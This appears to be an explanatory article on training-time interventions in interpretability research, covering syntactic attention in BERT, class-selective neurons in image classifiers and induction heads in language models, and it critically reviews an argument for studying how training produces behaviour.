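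The penalty can sometimes shrink a neuron's activation without reducing the neuron's effect. In the two-weight French network, the neuron's activation on French text is *u*, and it adds *uv* to the score of French words. If the researcher adds λ*u*² to the loss, training can lower *u* from 1 to 0.1 and raise *v* from 1 to 10. The product *uv* is still 1, so the neuron has the same effect as before. A penalty can also suppress other things that the network needs.

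### Attention to grammatical neighbours

The most thoroughly studied case is grammar in BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 of its attention heads. For each word, they treated the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of a grammatical partner, such as the verb that takes a noun as its object. They compared the best head for each relation with the best fixed rule, such as always choosing the word two places to the left.

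| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct object and verb** | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| **Determiner (such as "the") and noun** | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| **Subject and verb** | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| **Noun modifying another noun** | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| **All relations together** | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Choosing the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the scores a little, but it can hardly explain a gap of 47 points for direct objects. No single head did well at grammar in general, but a probe that combined all the heads with information about the words themselves found the correct grammatical partner for 77 per cent of words.

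None of this shows that BERT uses the pattern. Clark and colleagues also found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a marker that separates passages of text. They estimated that changing this attention would barely alter BERT's output, so a head can attend strongly to something without affecting the output much.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, provided evidence about which heads a model uses, though in translation models rather than BERT. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates, which gradually switched off the heads whose removal harmed translation least. In an English–Russian model, they removed 38 of the 48 heads that read the source sentence, and the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, fell by only 0.15 points from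 about 30. Heads that tracked grammatical relations or neighbouring words were among the last to go. As the number of heads fell, some that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well, which suggests that tracking grammar mattered more to the model's performance than which head did it.

New models were then trained from scratch with exactly the heads that had survived pruning. With 36 of the original 144 heads remaining, the pruned model scored 29.06 and the new one 28.56. The gap was small, but the new model did worse in all seven such comparisons. A model may therefore need more heads to learn a task than to perform it, and a pruning experiment measures only how many it needs to perform it.

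### A sudden rise, but no correlation

Chen, Saphra and colleagues thought this evidence was too weak to show that BERT needs its grammatical heads. They call the presence of these heads syntactic attention structure, and they score it by choosing the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often that head finds a word's partner. They test grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In the pair "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", the model is right if it scores the first sentence higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

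The first test was whether syntactic attention correlated with performance across 25 published BERT models that differed only in their seeds. Models with more syntactic attention were no better at predicting hidden words or at grammar. If grammar depends on this attention, some correlation would be expected, unless all 25 models already had as much of it as they could use. Because of that possibility, the comparison can't settle whether grammar depends on syntactic attention.

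Chen and colleagues trained BERT with three new seeds. In every run, syntactic attention rose sharply within a brief window while the error on hidden words fell steeply, from roughly step 20,000 to step 30,000. The attention score then levelled off, but the error kept falling, and the grammar score changed abruptly shortly afterwards. These abrupt changes remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, so a scoring threshold did not cause them.

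We would expect this sequence if BERT builds its grammatical ability on syntactic attention. It would also occur if BERT learned both from the same new information about sentences but took longer to learn the grammar.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

To separate these possibilities, Chen and colleagues changed the loss to

*L*(*x*) = *L*₀(*x*) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

where *L*₀ is the error on hidden words, *i* runs over the words of a text, and *j* runs over the words that depend grammatically on word *i*. The penalty for each pair is

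γ(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) = max *αᵢⱼ* + max *αⱼᵢ*

where *αᵢⱼ* is the attention from word *i* to word *j*, and each maximum is over every head in every layer. A separate program parsed the training text to find the pairs.

For example, "nests" depends on "builds" in "The bird builds ugly nests". If the most attention that any head gives from "builds" to "nests" is 0.3, and the most in the other direction is 0.8, then γ is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. With λ = 0.001, the pair adds 0.0011 to the loss. Because the formula uses the maximum across heads, moving the attention to a different head does not lower the penalty.

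The researchers trained models with three random seeds in each of four conditions and compared them after 100,000 steps. In one condition, they suppressed syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps. They also gave each model some further training on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Training | Error on hidden words | GLUE | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
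| **Promoted throughout** | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| **Suppressed throughout** | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| **Suppressed for 3,000 steps** | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered the grammar score by 0.07, and neither of the sudden breaks clearly occurred. Tests on a finished BERT could not have provided this evidence of a causal link. However, the standard errors of the two grammar scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so the difference is only about twice its standard error. Promoting syntactic attention beyond the level BERT normally develops did not improve the grammar score and made the other two scores much worse.

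Brief suppression early in training reduced the model's error from 1.77 to 1.75, which was statistically significant, but the rise in its grammar score from 0.74 to 0.75 was well within the noise. The reduction in error may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers tried several lengths of suppression and chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest error. The advantage was also no longer significant with longer training.

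The timing of the suppression mattered more than these small gains suggest. Syntactic attention appeared earlier and rose further than usual after brief suppression, but after prolonged suppression it never made its sudden rise, even once the penalty was lifted. Theworst models were those whose penalty was lifted around step 6,000, when the suppressed networks were in the middle of their own sharp improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which relies more on distant words.

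### Whether "necessary" is the right word

Models trained with syntactic attention suppressed scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where chance is 0.50. Their gain of 0.17 over chance was about 70 per cent of the 0.24 gained in ordinary training, so on average BERT learned most of what BLiMP measures without the usual amount of syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues write that syntactic attention is "necessary for handling complex linguistic phenomena", but they partly accept this result when they add that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the abilities.

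However, a model might choose correctly in some pairs just by knowing which words often occur together, so part of the surviving 0.17 may not reflect grammar. An average over 67 sets cannot show whether this is the case. If suppressed models scored 0.50 on agreement between distant words, for example, it would be fair to call syntactic attention "necessary" for that ability. The averages support a narrower claim, that BERT needs syntactic attention, or something the penalty suppresses along with it, to reach its usual grammar score within 100,000 steps.

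The regulariser may suppress more than grammatical processing, because it penalises attention between grammatical partners whatever the attention is for. In "The bird builds ugly ___", for example, "builds" and "ugly" are the best clues to the hidden word even for a model that knows only which words go together and nothing about grammar. The regulariser makes both clues harder to use. Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest a broad effect of this kind, since the suppressed models no longer gave most of their attention to the nearest words.

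The authors acknowledge that the structure responsible may be only "strongly associated with" the one they measured. They reply that the penalty is narrowly aimed, and that grammatical ability always appeared after syntactic attention, even when they shifted that attention to different times. The second point rules out the idea that the two merely follow separate timetables. It does not rule out a shared factor, because a penalty that delayed the use of nearby words in general would delay both. A control penalty could help to decide, if it applied to the same number of word pairs, equally close together and equally good at predicting each other, but with no grammatical link.

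### Neurons that prefer one class

Class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of image, have a similar history. The usual measure is the selectivity index

*SI* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

where *μ*₁ is the neuron's average activation on the class that excites it most and *μ*₂ is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has an index of 4/8, or 0.5. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

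Ablation studies disagreed about whether selective neurons matter. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) recounts that Morcos and others found in 2018 that a network's ability to generalise was unrelated, or even negatively related, to the selectivity of its neurons. Another team confirmed this for single neurons but found that selectivity seemed beneficial when they removed neurons cumulatively. A third found that removing neurons reduced accuracy on particular classes but improved it on others, so overall accuracy changed little. Redundancy could explain some of the disagreement, but no ablation could show whether the networks had to learn selective neurons in the first place.

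Leavitt and Morcos therefore added λ times the average selectivity index to the loss and trained networks with 20 random seeds at each setting. The first network, ResNet18, learned to classify small photographs from the Tiny ImageNet collection. With ordinary training, its average selectivity was 0.35 and its accuracy 51.57 per cent. At λ = 1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. At λ = 3, selectivity was only 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, but stronger suppression reduced accuracy. A second network, trained on a different set of images, lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 and only about 2 per cent when it fell by a factor of 20.

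Promoting selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting. At the strength of 5, ResNet18's accuracy was down to about 25 per cent.

The penalty might have only spread the same selectivity over several neurons, where a measure of single neurons would miss it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. These too became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two layers, where it made little difference. So the penalty mostly reduced selectivity, as intended. With 20 seeds and effects this clear, the results are strong evidence that image classifiers of this kind can learn with far less selectivity than they normally develop. They do not show that the networks can do without information about classes, because a neuron that responds to dogs, wolves and foxes carries plenty of it but has a lower selectivity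 index than one that responds only to dogs.

### Useful only at the start

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks develop selective neurons if they hardly need them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they examined checkpoints of ResNet-50, a larger image classifier. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first of 90 epochs, or full passes through the training images. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

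Ablation at successive checkpoints gave a matching result. Removing the most selective neurons from the early and middle layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, although the trend was less clear in one of the three groups of layers. Removing random neurons did about equal damage throughout training, and even in the first epochs it did more damage than removing the most selective ones.

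Ranadive and colleagues then used a penalty to suppress selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting it at different times, with five seeds for each main condition. Networks penalized from the beginning of training ended with clearly lower accuracy. When the penalty began after the first epoch, or at any later point up to the fifth, networks did almost as well as those with no penalty. The researchers conclude that selective neurons in these layers are vestigial. They suggest that a new network is so close to linear that its later layers can use crude class signals from the earlier ones as a shortcut.

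This seems to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos, who suppressed selectivity from the start and sometimes improved accuracy. Differences in penalty strength explain most of the conflict. Ranadive and colleagues used λ = 20 and found little difference at λ = 1, where Leavitt and Morcos had their best result.

The strength of the penalty also weakens the conclusion, because a very large extra term in the loss might disrupt the first epoch whatever it penalised. Strongly promoting selectivity in the first few epochs also made the networks worse. This result fits that explanation as well as it fits the researchers' view that networks naturally learn about the right amount. Penalising and promoting selectivity both made the networks predict some classes too often for a few epochs. An equally strong penalty on an irrelevant property would have been a useful control. When the researchers lifted the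 penalty after the first few epochs, the networks slowly recovered over 20 epochs or more, so early selectivity seems to help training but isn't essential.

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos are authors of both selectivity studies, and Leavitt is also an author of the BERT study. Replications by other groups would strengthen this evidence.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

When a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict it as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what is in its prompt without changing its weights. Some of the evidence came from training checkpoints, which showed that induction heads form abruptly early in training and that in-context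 learning improves in the same short window.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the proposal on 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. It compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task shown by a prompt's examples. If a prompt gives several countries with their capitals, for instance, their output encodes something like "name the capital". Each prompt in the study had ten examples and a new question.

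In Yin and Steinhardt's first test, removing either induction heads or function vector heads reduced accuracy. But some heads scored highly as both kinds, so they repeated the test with those heads left out of both groups. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function vector heads still did a lot of harm. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

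Much of the disagreement with the earlier work arises because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks with examples. In most of the larger models, removing induction heads affected the first measure more than removing function vector heads did, and the reverse was true for the second measure. The earlier finding may therefore be right about the quantity Olsson and colleagues measured but wrong as an account of how models learn tasks from examples.

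In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. They point out that heads with both functions could produce a similar pattern, and that removing induction heads during training would be a better test.

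Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to that test by removing the incentive to copy. Whenever a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair in the text, they left its second token out of the loss. In a story that mentions "Harry Potter" twice, the model is not trained to predict the second "Potter" after "Harry". For a model with a billion weights, this excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens from the loss.

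The intervention reduced copying. At step 5,000, an ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for the altered model. A control model, for which the researchers excluded the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5 per cent. The drop was therefore due to which tokens they excluded, not how many.

Yet the altered model still learned tasks whose answers it could not simply copy, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. It averaged 19.5 per cent accuracy over 34 such tasks, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6 per cent. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. That lead probably overstates the altered model's ability, because having learned not to repeat itself helps when the right answer is never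 a repetition. The two models began to improve on these tasks at similar times.

So the sudden formation of induction heads does not seem necessary for learning this kind of task. Induction heads themselves may still be necessary, because the altered model had some, though they were fewer and weaker. The main comparison used one seed per condition, though two supplementary runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

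Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads by mixing short sequences of random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, into the early training data of models with up to a billion weights. Induction heads became more active, but accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt did not reliably improve, just as more syntactic attention in BERT did not improve the related ability. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most damage in models trained only on natural text. The copied sequences seem to have produced many overlapping induction heads that the models depended on less.

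Induction heads are still essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing them reduced two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A claim that induction heads "drive in-context learning" is therefore incomplete without the task and the size of the model.

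### The case for studying training

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), Biderman, Khan, Saphra and colleagues argue from cases like these that a science of AI must study how training produces behaviour. The title refers to film-makers who leave problems to be corrected after shooting. One of the paper's examples is DALL-E 2, an image generator that mostly drew white men when asked for a CEO. OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias unchanged.

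They accept that explaining why a finished model gave a particular output can be useful, especially for companies that must answer for their products. But they think asking why the model developed the behaviour is scientifically more informative, because the answer can apply to every model that the same process would produce. They would judge progress by three abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing training that reliably gives a desired result. Developers can already predict a large model's overall loss from smaller runs, but nobody can yet reliably predict which passages it will memorise.

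Some of the evidence is more mixed than their summary suggests. They write that selective neurons "were revealed to damage model performance", but reducing selectivity improved performance in only one of the three kinds of network that Leavitt and Morcos tested. They also treat the link between syntactic attention and grammatical ability as confirmed, without discussing how much of that ability remained when syntactic attention was suppressed.

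Biderman and colleagues respond to several objections to studying training. One is that engineering succeeds without theory, and they reply that fixes found by trial and error often fail in new conditions. Another is that networks are too complex for a theory, and they reply that even approximate theories, such as those for predicting loss, are useful. A third is that safety work cannot wait, and they reply that studying training would supplement urgent safeguards without replacing them.

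A more practical objection is that these experiments require many training runs. The BERT comparison needed 12, and the main selectivity experiments needed 20 for every setting. Developers are unlikely to train their largest models a dozen times to test one feature. Even with a billion weights, Şahin and colleagues' main comparison had only one run per condition.

Smaller models are cheaper to train, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. Someone who studied only Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model would have misjudged how much induction heads matter in the larger ones. Researchers can also save money by stopping a run early if the feature and the skill both appear early. Function vector heads, for example, appear at step 16,000, only 11 per cent of the way through Pythia's training. To test whether a feature is still needed later on, researchers can start from a saved checkpoint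 and suppress the feature from there, so they don't have to repeat the earlier training. Neither shortcut helps with an ability that appears only at the end of training in the largest models.

The other objection is that retraining produces a new model, which may work differently from the original. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's model uses applicants' postcodes to refuse loans. If the auditor retrains the model with its postcode feature suppressed, the new model might refuse the same people based on their surnames. This would show that the feature wasn't necessary for learning to refuse them, but the bank's original model might still rely on postcodes. To find out, the auditor has to intervene on the original model.

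The reverse mistake is to infer from retraining that the finished model still needs a feature, when the feature may be vestigial, like the selective neurons in ResNet-50. Biderman and colleagues describe the same confusion in research on which training examples cause a model's behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how each example affected one particular model in its actual training run. Both questions are reasonable, but researchers often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.
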